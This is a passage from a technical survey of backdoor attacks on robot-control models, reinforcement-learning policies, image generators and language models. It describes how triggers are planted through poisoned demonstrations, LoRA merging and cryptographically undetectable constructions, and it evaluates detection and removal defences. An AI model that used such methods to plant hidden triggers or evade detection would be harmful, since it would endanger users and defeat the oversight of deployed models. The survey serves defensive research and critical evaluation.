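‖h(clean) − h₀(clean)‖² − α‖h(triggered) − h(clean)‖²

Here h is the internal representation of an image, h₀ is the representation in a frozen copy of the original model, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the representations of clean images as they were, and the second pushes those of triggered images away from them. In one test, the similarity between clean and triggered representations fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

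The attacker then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so the rest never learns to handle a triggered representation. When the trigger appears, the arm starts normally, then gradually drifts off course and fails to grasp the object.

*BadVLA* calculates attack success by multiplying the proportional drop in task success with the trigger by the share of normal performance kept without it, both relative to the original model. In one LIBERO-10 test, the backdoored model completed 95.0% of tasks without the trigger and none with it, while the original model completed 96.7% in both cases. The score is 1 × 95.0 ÷ 96.7, or 98.2%. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, attacks on versions of OpenVLA, an open robot model, scored 98.3% when the trigger was a block of pixels, 97.8% when it was a red mug and 96.1% when it was a red stick. All of these tests were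 simulated, including those with the mug and the stick.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks π0, a model that generates movements by *flow matching*. The model starts from random noise ε and follows a learned velocity towards the movement A. At time τ, which runs from 0 to 1, the training example is τA + (1 − τ)ε, and the correct velocity is A − ε. If the noise is −0.2 and the movement should be 0.6, the velocity is 0.8. If the attacker wants a movement of 0.1 instead, the velocity is 0.3.

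FlowHijack trains the model to produce the attacker's velocity when the trigger is visible. It limits this training to τ up to 0.4 to make the change harder to find. An and colleagues argue that the rest of the process amplifies this early error, but the numbers in the example don't support that explanation. At τ = 0.4 the example has reached −0.08 instead of 0.12, and an accurate clean model would still steer it from there to 0.6. More likely, the training also changes how the model behaves later in the process.

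In one version of the attack, the arm moves to a fixed pose. In a subtler version, the attacker adds a small constant to each correct movement so the gripper narrowly misses its object. An additional loss term keeps the learned velocity's magnitude close to normal, because sudden fast movements might reveal the attack.

The trigger can also be subtle, such as an upside-down cup. In LIBERO-Goal, this cup made every task fail, whereas an upright cup or one lying on its side activated the backdoor only about 10% of the time. Across the four suites, the subtler version of FlowHijack made 64.4% to 100% of tasks fail when the upside-down cup was present, compared with 11.2% to 68.9% for BadVLA adapted to the same model. An and colleagues suggest that BadVLA has trouble separating upright and upside-down cups because image models learn to represent them similarly. With an obvious white block as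 the trigger, BadVLA worked slightly better than the subtler version of FlowHijack.

### Making the robot do a chosen task

Failure rates can exaggerate an attack's effect, because a poor model often fails even without an attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on robot-control models. In one of their tests, a backdoored version of the model SpatialVLA completed only 19% of LIBERO-10 tasks without the trigger. If every failure counted as a successful attack, the attack's success rate would be 81% even if the trigger had no effect.

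Making a robot perform a task of the attacker's choosing is much harder than making it fail. To move a cup, the arm has to approach it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. If the trigger gives the attacker control of each stage with an independent probability of 0.7, the attacker has a 99% chance (1 − 0.3⁴) of disrupting at least one stage, which is enough to make the robot fail. Completing a chosen task requires control of all four stages, which has a probability of only 24% (0.7⁴). In practice, one imprecise movement also makes the next stage harder, because the arm reaches a position that few poisoned demonstrations cover.

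Li and colleagues designed BackdoorVLA to make a robot perform a task chosen by the attacker. In 4% of the demonstrations, they put an object such as a popcorn container in the scene, added the word "magic" to the instruction and replaced the whole sequence of movements with one for the attacker's task. They then trained the model as usual. When the trigger was present, the robot completed the attacker's task 58.4% of the time on average across three models and the four LIBERO suites.

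In a comparison in *BadVLA*, ordinary data poisoning left the models unable to complete any task, even without the trigger. That poisoning paired triggered images with random movements. BackdoorVLA's demonstrations contained coherent movements, and its models kept most of their normal ability. The failure in *BadVLA* therefore does not show that ordinary poisoning is unworkable.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reduced the poisoning rate to 1%. At that rate, training on the clean demonstrations tends to undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones. The attack deals with this in two stages. In the first, the attacker keeps the model fixed and optimises the colours, position and size of a three-dimensional trigger object, to draw the model's attention away from the object named in the instruction and to bring its movements closer to those of the attacker's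 chosen task.

The attacker then trains two LoRA add-ons, one on clean demonstrations and one on poisoned ones, so that the clean data cannot directly overwrite the backdoor. A correction to the second add-on's updates limits the harm to normal behaviour. Finally, the attacker merges both into the model's weights:

W′ = (I + T)(W + C)

where W is an original weight matrix, C is the change from the clean add-on, T is the change from the backdoor add-on and I is the identity matrix. The victim receives a single model with no separate add-on to inspect.

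The triggered robot completed the attacker's chosen task 78.2% of the time, averaged over four models and four suites. Clean performance fell by 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues also tested BackdoorVLA at a 1% poisoning rate, and its average success ranged from 10.6% to 17.9%. The 10.6% was for OpenVLA, on which Li and colleagues had reported 61.1% at a 2% poisoning rate. The two studies used different set-ups, so the lower poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop.

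As with TooBad, the attacker has to run the training, in this case to keep the two add-ons apart, so someone who only supplies 1% of the demonstrations could not carry out this attack. The main benefits of the low rate are that the attacker has to record fewer malicious demonstrations and that the model keeps more of its normal performance.

The table gives success rates in simulation for each suite. The BadVLA results use the block of pixels as the trigger, and the FlowHijack results use the upside-down cup and the subtler version of the attack.

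| Attack and model | Attacker's aim | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, OpenVLA | Failure | 100% | 98.4% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| FlowHijack, π0 | Failure | 91.1% | 73.1% | 100% | 64.4% |
| BackdoorVLA, OpenVLA | Chosen task | 90.0% | 100% | 92.2% | 19.2% |
| BackdoorVLA, π0-fast | Chosen task | 82.2% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| 1% poisoning, OpenVLA | Chosen task | 74.2% | 80.4% | 82.4% | 64.0% |
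| 1% poisoning, π0 | Chosen task | 81.8% | 84.2% | 76.4% | 70.8% |

BackdoorVLA's low score with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 fits the calculation above, since longer tasks give the robot more chances to go wrong. Li and colleagues also attribute the low score to the variety of tasks in this suite, which a few poisoned demonstrations cannot cover. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased the score from 19.2% to 49.4%.

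### Results on a real robot arm

FlowHijack and the 1% attack were also demonstrated on real robots, but *AttackVLA* has the clearest figures. Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a seven-joint Franka arm, controlled by π0-fast, over 200 trials. In the BackdoorVLA tests, the instruction was to put a blue cup on a plate. One backdoored model was meant to pick up a piece of fried chicken instead and drop it in a rubbish bin, and another was meant to put the chicken on the plate. The trigger was a blue cube on the table together with the word "magic" in the instruction.

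The arm completed the attacker's task in 50.0% of triggered trials on average. Without the trigger, it completed its normal task only 60.0% of the time. Even a perfect backdoor might not raise the attacker's success rate much above 60%, because both tasks require the same skills.

Li and colleagues describe the real-world results as lower than those in simulation. This is not clearly true for BackdoorVLA, which averaged 48.2% on the same model in LIBERO, though on different tasks. The gap is much larger for TabVLA, an older attack that makes the gripper open. With a visual trigger, TabVLA succeeded 94.0% of the time on this model in simulation and 20.0% on the real arm.

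TabVLA may have lost more because of its type of trigger. The difficulty of the movement cannot explain the larger loss, because TabVLA had the simpler target behaviour. On the real arm, TabVLA's only trigger was the blue cube, while BackdoorVLA used both an object and a typed word, which lighting and camera angle do not affect. In simulation, BackdoorVLA worked better with the word alone (66.7%) than with the object alone (46.2%) or with both (58.4%). Its 50.0% on the real arm is weak evidence that an object on a table can hijack a robot, because the attacker also had to get a word into the instruction.

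## What has been proved about planting, detecting and neutralising backdoors

A proof can cover every attack or defence of a certain kind, including ones that nobody has tried, while an experiment covers one attack on one model. However, a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. Most existing proofs concern classifiers, so their relevance here depends on how far their arguments also apply to policies and generators.

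### When poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor

The proofs for SleeperNets assume an attacker who can rewrite rewards. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses an attacker who can only alter training data. This attacker randomly selects a share ρ of the samples, adds the same trigger η to each input and changes each label to 0. The attack succeeds if, as the dataset grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error on clean inputs.

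They prove that the attack works best when the trigger moves inputs to places where clean data almost never lies. The error is at most

r/(1 − ρ) + C · (h/(1 − ρ))^α on clean inputs

r/ρ + C · (h/ρ)^α on triggered inputs

Here r is the model's error on the poisoned mixture, and C and α depend on how the error is measured. The important quantity is h, the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. More data reduces r but does not change h.

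Suppose clean inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the trigger has length 4. Then h is 62% for a horizontal trigger and 4.6% for a vertical one. The attacker should therefore choose the direction in which clean data varies least.

The main step of the proof measures how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. Suppose the poisoning rate is 10% and, near some point, clean inputs have a density of 0.4 and triggered inputs 0.01. Poisoned samples then make up 0.001 / 0.361, or about 0.3%, of the training data near that point, so they hardly affect the model's answer there. If the two densities were equal, the share would be 10%.

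The proof assumes that clean data becomes steadily rarer with distance from each class average, that the trigger is long enough compared with the gap between the classes, and that the learner performs about as well on the poisoned mixture as on clean data. For normally distributed data, the trigger's length must then grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training samples. Going from a thousand samples to a million therefore requires a trigger about 1.4 times as long. If clean data does not vary in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. The corner pixel in *BadNets*, which is dark in every normal digit, comes close to this case.

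Wang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two classes. As predicted, triggers at right angles to the line between the class averages worked best. But the data also varied least in that direction, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low variance from that of moving inputs away from both classes. On CIFAR-10, doubling the brightness of a square patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) raised accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99%, which supports the prediction about size.

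The theory keeps the poisoning rate ρ fixed while the dataset grows, and Wang and colleagues leave open what happens when ρ shrinks towards zero. ρ does shrink this way in the pretraining experiments, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at a rate of 0.00016%. The bound for triggered inputs divides by ρ, so it is too loose to be of much use at such low rates.

### The theorem for conditional generators

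A conditional generator learns which outputs go with an input, such as a class label or a prompt. Wang and colleagues prove that if clean inputs do not vary in some direction, an attacker can shift an input by any amount in that direction and pair the shifted input with any distribution of outputs. Shifted inputs never coincide with clean ones, so the poisoned data contains no contradictions, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn both sets of outputs.

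The proofs for generators include no counterpart to the result on normally distributed data, so they don't cover attacks like BadDiffusion, whose trigger is in starting noise that varies in every direction. The theorem applies much better to a trigger word that never appears in clean prompts, but it still assumes plenty of data and a flexible learner. The ordinary poisoned LoRA add-on for "cool car" had neither, and it succeeded only 5.4% of the time.

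To check the theorem, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model to draw MNIST digits by class and added an eleventh class, "10", whose training images were sevens with a square patch in the lower right corner. The mean squared error between generated and target images was below 0.01, both for class "10" and for the original classes. This is an easy test because a new class label cannot be confused with an old one. It shows that the model could learn eleven classes, but not how the size or direction of a trigger affects a generator.

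### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could secretly build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, reverses the decision. The paper proves that the bank may be unable to detect the backdoor, whatever tests it runs on the classifier, unless it can break standard cryptography.

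The proof has two versions. In the *black-box* version, the bank can submit as many applications as it has time for but cannot look inside the classifier. In the *white-box* version, it also sees every weight and all the training data. In both, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no test that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem) can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing.

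The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. Anyone who found an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.

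Someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the signature check, which this construction does not hide, but could not find an input that passes it. Trigger inversion, which succeeded against TrojDRL's targeted attack, would therefore fail here even with full access to the weights.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor itself, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for simple networks. The main one has a single hidden layer of cosine functions. The training program draws the first layer's weights at random and never changes them, and it learns only how to combine the cosines. The company follows this procedure exactly, except that it draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, and

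cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

Every hidden value therefore changes sign. If the classifier approves a loan when the weighted sum is positive, changing the sum from 0.2 to −0.2 makes it reject the loan.

Telling these weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), but it relies on a different assumption. Detection by spectral signatures would fail against both constructions unless it also solved the underlying problems. Proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would not rule out a backdoor unless the bank could also verify the random numbers the program used. The weakness of the cosine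 construction is that the same key works for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it.

Retraining does not always remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. A user who fine-tuned such a network would presumably notice that it learned nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

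### Does the argument reach policies and generators?

Goldwasser and colleagues state their theorems for supervised classifiers, but the black-box argument does not depend on class labels. A backdoor that checks the input for a valid signature could also change a policy's action or a language model's answer. A tester who ran the policy for millions of steps would see a difference only if an observation contained a valid signature. This extension assumes that the environment never produces valid signatures by itself.

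Presenting the trigger is harder, because the signature has to reach the model almost exactly as the attacker computed it. An attacker can do this easily through a text prompt, an uploaded picture or a sensor feed they control. It would be much harder with a sticker that a moving camera films from different angles, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor tolerate some noise.

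The white-box argument applies to fewer kinds of model. It would seem to cover a policy with two actions, such as wait and go, if the policy used a fixed layer of random cosines, because tampered weights that look random still look random after any efficient training of the next layer. But the proof does not cover models whose layers are all trained, such as modern policies, diffusion models and language models.

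These theorems show that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor. They do not imply that the attacks in earlier sections are undetectable, because none of those attacks uses a cryptographic problem to hide its trigger.

### Removing triggers by projection

Even when a backdoor cannot be detected, it may still be possible to make it harmless. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can work for a user who has downloaded a policy and lacks the resources to retrain it. The user first runs the policy somewhere safe, such as an enclosed test track, and records the observations. The user then applies singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these observations vary most, which span the *safe subspace*. After deployment, the user projects every observation onto this subspace before passing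 it to the policy.

For example, suppose a robot has two speed sensors that always agree, and we record each reading as its difference from the average speed. Clean observations might be (2, 2), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2), which all lie on a diagonal line. Projecting an observation onto this line replaces both readings with their mean. The table shows how this projection affects three triggers when the true observation is (2, 2).

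| Trigger | What the policy would see | After projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | Trigger removed |
| (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | Trigger partly removed, but both readings are still 1 too high |
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | Trigger unchanged |

The guarantee covers only triggers like the first, which lie entirely outside the safe subspace. It also assumes that the policy is optimal when no trigger is present, that a small change in the observation changes its action probabilities only slightly, and that triggered observations are not too large on average. The expected return with the defence, under attack, is then below the best possible return by at most

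L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, D is the number of values in an observation, and the λs are the variances of the clean data in the directions that the projection discards. The error ε comes from estimating the safe subspace from limited data. To keep it this small with high probability, the user needs a number of clean samples that grows in proportion to

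D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

and that increases further if the safe and discarded directions have similar variances.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first arises because the projection discards some useful detail even when there is no attack. The second, from the trigger, is zero because projecting the triggered observation onto the true safe subspace gives the same result as projecting the clean one. The third comes from the difference between the true subspace and the estimated one.

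The guarantee is about return, so it also covers attacks whose damage comes later. In a small example by Bharti and colleagues, one triggered step leads the agent to take an immediate reward of 1 and give up a future return of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

At that discount factor, however, the bound is very loose. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a return above 100, but the first term of the bound is 10,000 · L times the square root of the discarded variance. If L is 1, the bound is informative only when the discarded variance is below 0.0001. The guarantee also requires many samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by 10,000. In practice the defence may need far less data. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) applied it to policies that manage mobile networks in *ORAN-DEFEND* and report full recovery of the return with a sample size of eight.

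### Why in-distribution triggers break the guarantee

A trigger made of things that occur in clean data can lie inside the safe subspace, like (1, 1) in the example. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) demonstrated this in Breakout, where the ball knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger was a missing tile in a place where normal play would not produce one. Clean recordings contain many missing tiles, so the projection has to preserve them, and it preserved the trigger too. Changing the number of dimensions in the safe subspace made little difference. The projection did remove a white square in the corner of the screen, which never appears in normal play.

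A projection that treats observations one at a time also cannot remove a pattern that exists only in their sequence. An opponent's pause can be such a pattern, because each observation during the pause may be ordinary.

Other papers have nevertheless adopted the assumption that triggers lie outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports complete recovery from adapted versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, but Uddin and colleagues moved every trigger outside that subspace for these main tests. When they allowed triggers to overlap with the normal signal, recovery depended on how much of the trigger lay outside the subspace. A detector based on the discarded part of each observation did no better than chance, although a nonlinear classifier could still separate triggered from clean observations perfectly. Even an attack paper, *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement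 Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), restricts its attacker to triggers outside the safe subspace, which projection removes.

According to the theory of planting, the easiest triggers to plant lie in directions where clean data hardly varies, and the projection defence removes those directions. An attacker who expects this defence has to use a trigger that resembles clean data. Such a trigger may be harder for the model to learn, although the experiments with in-distribution triggers gave mixed results.

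### Removal without detection

Averaging a model's answers over many copies of an input, each with random noise added, can also neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that this smoothing works against triggers much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input.

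Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model far from the input in question. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers (modulo some n) gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 3, and asks the program for 7 + 3, 5 − 3, and the sum of those two answers. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 12.

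The same idea works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To estimate the correct output at an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through x*, runs the model on them, and extends the line through the two outputs back to x*. If the outputs are 14 at a distance of 4 and 15 at a distance of 5, the estimate at x* is 10. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates.

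The hard part of the proof is choosing the two points so that each, on its own, is a typical random input. An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy test can corrupt only a small share of typical inputs, so most of the model's outputs at such points are accurate, whatever the attacker has done near x*. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input values n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n samples. However, the method can magnify small errors in the outputs by a factor proportional to n. If the second output were 15.1 instead of 15, the answer at x* would be 9.6.

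Goldwasser and colleagues have related results for polynomials and for functions dominated by a few large Fourier coefficients, such as shallow decision trees. For the latter, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify the large coefficients, then estimates their values from fresh data. This produces a complete new model that is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

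These guarantees depend on only one property of the suspect model, its average accuracy, which the defender can measure. They also require the task's correct outputs to have one of these simple forms and its inputs to follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the linear and Fourier cases. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) studied the reverse situation, in which the attacker chooses the task but the input is drawn at random, and found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

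Neither policies nor generators fit these assumptions well. The best action is rarely a linear or polynomial function of a camera image, and the distribution of an agent's observations depends on what the agent does. A prompt given to a generator usually has many acceptable outputs, so there is no single correct value to recover from other queries.

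## Tests of detection and removal methods

Most defences for policies and generators adapt an idea that first worked on classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a defence for classifiers, can test each candidate trigger immediately by checking which label the classifier outputs. A policy may act for dozens of steps before the harm shows, and an image generator has no fixed set of labels to test. A defence for these models therefore needs another sign that it has found a trigger, and that sign largely determines which attacks it can detect.

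### Searching for an opponent's moves

An agent with a BACKDOORL backdoor starts to lose after its opponent makes certain moves. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for those moves by training a new opponent against the suspect agent. The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's. The opponent moves for 10 steps in games between humanoid robots, or 40 in a race between four-legged ones, and then does nothing for another 50 while a program adds up the agent's rewards. An agent without a backdoor should do well against an opponent that does nothing, so a collapse then suggests that the earlier moves triggered a backdoor. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent fails gradually. In a preliminary test, its total reward became clearly abnormal only after about 40 steps.

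In the four-legged race, the program needs a threshold for what counts as a collapse. It first runs the agent 500 times against an inactive opponent and records the loss, meaning the total reward with its sign reversed. The threshold is

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where MAD is the median distance of the 500 losses from their own median. If the median is 10 and the MAD is 5, a loss of 39.7 or more counts as a collapse. In the humanoid games, the program simply checks whether the agent falls over.

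The defender needs the game and its rewards, but not the agent's weights or training data. Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and classified all of them correctly. But a single search often fails. Within 2,000 rounds of training, at least 11.6% of searches found a trigger for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. The defender therefore repeats the search from different random starting conditions and flags the agent if any search finds a trigger. No search found one in a clean agent.

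Three starting conditions cannot be enough to catch every backdoored agent in the hardest cases, although Guo and colleagues state that they are. If each attempt has an 11.6% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 31% chance of at least one success, and the defender would need 38 attempts for a 99% chance. A full search takes about six hours on one graphics processor, but most successful searches finish in less than half that time.

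The comparison with clean agents also has a weakness. In most of the games, the backdoored agents were LSTMs trained by imitation, while the clean ones were simpler networks without memory, so some of the difference in how they reacted to strange opponents may come from the type of network. In sumo, the backdoored humanoids were so fragile that even an untrained opponent could trigger them.

To remove a backdoor, Guo and colleagues record games in which the trigger works, replace the agent's actions with better ones, and train the agent to imitate the corrected games together with normal ones. This step requires access to the agent's weights. The agents' winning rate was at least 3% higher than after the plain fine-tuning tried in the BACKDOORL paper.

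*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. The search simulates many sequences of moves, focusing mostly on those that have already hurt the agent. Because moves are continuous, it cannot try them all. It picks some at random and the rest from the region closer to the most harmful move so far than to any other move it has tried. For example, if it has tried 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 0.5 did the most harm, the next non-random move comes from between 0.3 and 0.7.

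The table shows how often a search found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile network, in which a malicious phone sends a sequence of signals to a backdoored controller.

| Suspect agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, responds to the trigger almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
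| Network controller, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

On four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves. Chen and colleagues suggest that these robots have so few ways to move that random exploration often hits a trigger. Good detection rates on such agents are therefore weak evidence of a good search. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

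The tree search does not need the agent's weights, but it needs a simulator that can be reset to an earlier state to try a different action. It also depends on the harm appearing within the search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. They planted all of these backdoors with BACKDOORL's method, using 10 backdoored policies per environment.

### Searching for a pattern in what an agent sees

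If the trigger is a patch on the screen or a changed sensor reading, the search for it is closer to the one in Neural Cleanse. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts with a trained policy and a clean environment, but no knowledge of the attack. The main difference from Neural Cleanse is that BIRD uses abnormal rewards to recover the trigger, because a policy has no wrong label for the search to target. BIRD then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor, which requires access to the weights.

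Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) independently tested BIRD in *BehaviorGuard*, a paper on a rival defence, using agents with TrojDRL backdoors. In Breakout, the trigger cut an agent's average score from 445.3 to 33.1, and BIRD raised it to 404.0, recovering about 90% of the loss. In three competitive games where opponents' moves acted as the trigger, BIRD restored the winning rate to between 85% and 90% of its normal level.

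Plan2Cleanse uses a different search for Atari games. It divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over them one at a time. If exactly one square changes the agent's action, that square receives a vote. For a plain white patch, 14 of 15 votes went to the correct square. When the same patch was shown to a clean agent, only 18 of 1,000 frames produced a vote, and no square received more than half of those votes.

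Painting over a patch can reveal a trigger only if the frame already contains it. Chen and colleagues collected their frames from games in which the patch appeared 10% of the time, but a defender who examined an agent before any attack would have no such frames. The method suits an operator who suspects an attack is under way, whereas Neural Cleanse and BIRD can work on clean observations.

### Searching for a shift in the noise

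BadDiffusion and similar attacks leave a mark that a defender can calculate. At the last step, a poisoned sample is roughly ε + r, the noise plus the trigger, and the network has learned to predict ε + k·r. Over many samples the random part averages out, which leaves k·r. On a common noise schedule, where the factor α for the last step is 0.98, k is

(1 − √0.98) / (1 − 0.98) ≈ 0.5

so the backdoored network's average prediction contains about half the shift. A clean network has learned to treat nearly everything at this step as noise and should tend to predict the whole shift. For a pixel with a trigger value of −0.5, the averages would be about −0.25 and −0.5.

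Elijah, a defence that An, Chou and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for a shift τ that minimises

‖average of M(ε + τ) − λτ‖

where M is the suspect network's prediction at the last step and λ is the expected share, here 0.5. A shift of zero also satisfies this condition, so a solution alone proves nothing. The defender must generate pictures from the shifted noise and check how similar they are. A clean model should still produce varied pictures, while BadDiffusion produces the same one every time. This second check plays the role of the class label in Neural Cleanse, and the defender does not have to know the target picture.

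TERD (2024) describes several attacks with one general formula, estimates the trigger, and refines the estimate by running several steps of the generation process. It then measures how far the shifted noise is from ordinary noise using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is half the sum of the squared shifts when both have a variance of 1. Shifting 196 noise values by 0.5 gives ½ × 196 × 0.25 = 24.5, compared with 0 for no shift. TERD can also use the recovered trigger to screen individual noise inputs. Diff-Cleanse (2024) combines trigger inversion with pruning.

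Elijah and Diff-Cleanse each report detection rates close to 100% across hundreds of models, and TERD reports no errors. The Elijah and Diff-Cleanse tests each covered three known attacks, which shift the starting noise in closely related ways. The high rates therefore support only the conclusion that these defences can recognise a fixed shift when the defender knows roughly what form it takes. They would not find a trigger word in a prompt, and a search confined to the first generation step could miss a pattern that enters later, as in TEMPO-Diffusion. The defender also needs the model's weights, because a website that only generates images does not reveal the noise predictions.

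### Reconstructing a trigger from a language model

Trigger inversion is harder with text because a program cannot change a word by a small amount to test whether the result improves. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible triggers of three tokens. The defender may also not know the target behaviour.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses memorisation to narrow the search for triggers. A language model can often reproduce parts of its training data, and a backdoored one may reproduce some of the poisoned examples. The scanner extracts such text from the suspect model, takes candidate triggers from it, and tests them for the unusual attention patterns and output probabilities that triggers tend to cause. It requires the model's weights but no retraining and no knowledge of the trigger or the target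 behaviour. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model.

This approach suits backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, where a fixed string leads to a recognisable change. It works less well against an abstract trigger, because there is no single string to recover. It also depends on how strongly the model has memorised the poisoned data. A trigger may be easier to recover if the model saw it in many nearly identical documents than if it saw it in varied prose, and Hu and colleagues' most persistent backdoors came from prose.

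### Unusual activity inside the model

Activation clustering sorts records by label, but an agent's records have no labels, so Vyas and colleagues compare an agent's activity with its normal range. Their trigger was in-distribution, like the missing tile in Breakout that the projection defence failed to remove. The agent had to get through a grid with a wall of lava and three extra lava squares. When the extra squares lined up with the wall to form a cross, the backdoored agent walked into the lava.

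The detector records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and computes each neuron's 2nd and 98th percentiles. Each neuron falls outside this range 4% of the time in normal use, so two or three of the 64 are likely to be outside it at any moment. The detector raises an alarm only when the number outside is unusually high. The defender needs the weights and a clean environment, but no triggered examples.

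The best version detected 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Both figures are probably optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues compared nine pairs of percentiles and 80 alarm levels and chose the best version by its results on triggered episodes, which a defender would not have. They also tested only one backdoored agent on one task.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate would be a problem if triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 episodes contain the trigger. The detector would catch 92 of them and raise 2,997 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. If each alarm hands control to a human driver, the driver would soon learn to ignore them. But the experiment does support the idea that a trigger made of ordinary objects can get past a filter on the observations and still cause unusual activity inside the network, since the agent has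 to respond to it differently.

For text-to-image models, the most convenient internal signal is the attention map that the cross-attention layers produce for each word of the prompt. In "a dog beside a tree", the maps for "dog" and "tree" normally have different shapes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *T2IShield* that a trigger makes the maps of different words look alike, presumably because the trigger determines the whole picture regardless of the other words.

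T2IShield flags prompts whose cross-attention maps are too similar, then finds the trigger by repeatedly splitting the prompt in half. It detected triggered prompts with an F1 score of 88.9%, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, and located the trigger with a score of 86.4%. The tests covered the text-encoder attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* and VillanDiffusion, both of which replace the whole picture. If a trigger only turns a dog into a cat or adds a small patch, most of the prompt still determines the picture, so the maps should be less alike.

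### Removing a backdoor by retraining

A user who suspects a backdoor could try to remove it by training the policy further. Yu and colleagues did this with the PPO algorithm, and the results varied widely. In Space Invaders, the agent's score with the trigger present rose from 114.1 to 752.0, above its original clean score of 722.2. In Breakout it rose from 33.1 to 309.0, still well below normal, and in Pong it barely changed, from 2.1 to 3.0. Retraining alone was also unreliable for classifiers.

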